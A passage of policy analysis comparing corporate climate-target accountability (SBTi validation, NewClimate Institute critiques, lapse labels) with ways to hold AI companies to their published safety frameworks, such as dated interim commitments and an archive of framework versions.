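Outside validation is useful even without a common unit, because a validator can check whether a promise is specific enough to test. But the SBTi approves targets, and a company can have an approved target and still do little to meet it. The NewClimate Institute complains for this reason that the system rewards ambition over action. Companies can also look for an easier validator, as Carrefour's case suggests. A validator of AI safety frameworks would therefore need to check what companies do as well as what they write, and governments or investors would have to agree on which validators count.

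Dated interim targets matter because companies seem to drop near-term promises first and keep the distant ones. An AI company can't sensibly promise a given level of risk by a given date, but it can promise to take a specific action by then. NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) praises climate targets of this kind, such as H&M's commitment to 100% renewable electricity across its suppliers by 2030. Anthropic similarly set a date for building a better way to attack its own classifiers. xAI promised to revise its draft framework within three months, and because it had named a date, outsiders could see that it was late.

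Visible consequences for lapses are probably the easiest of these to copy. The SBTi's label for lapses takes little effort to apply, and it got large companies to explain themselves in public. The British government's list of Seoul signatories has no such label, so readers cannot tell from it which companies never published a framework. METR's index records this, but METR was not a party to the pledge.

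A label for AI companies should apply to those that stay silent as well as those that admit failure. Otherwise it would punish companies for being honest, as the coverage of FedEx and Kraft Heinz may have done. The label would also require someone to keep every old version of every framework. The SBTi keeps no public archive of its past lists, which has made it hard for researchers to study the companies that dropped out. An archive of AI frameworks would be much cheaper to run because there are only about thirteen to follow.
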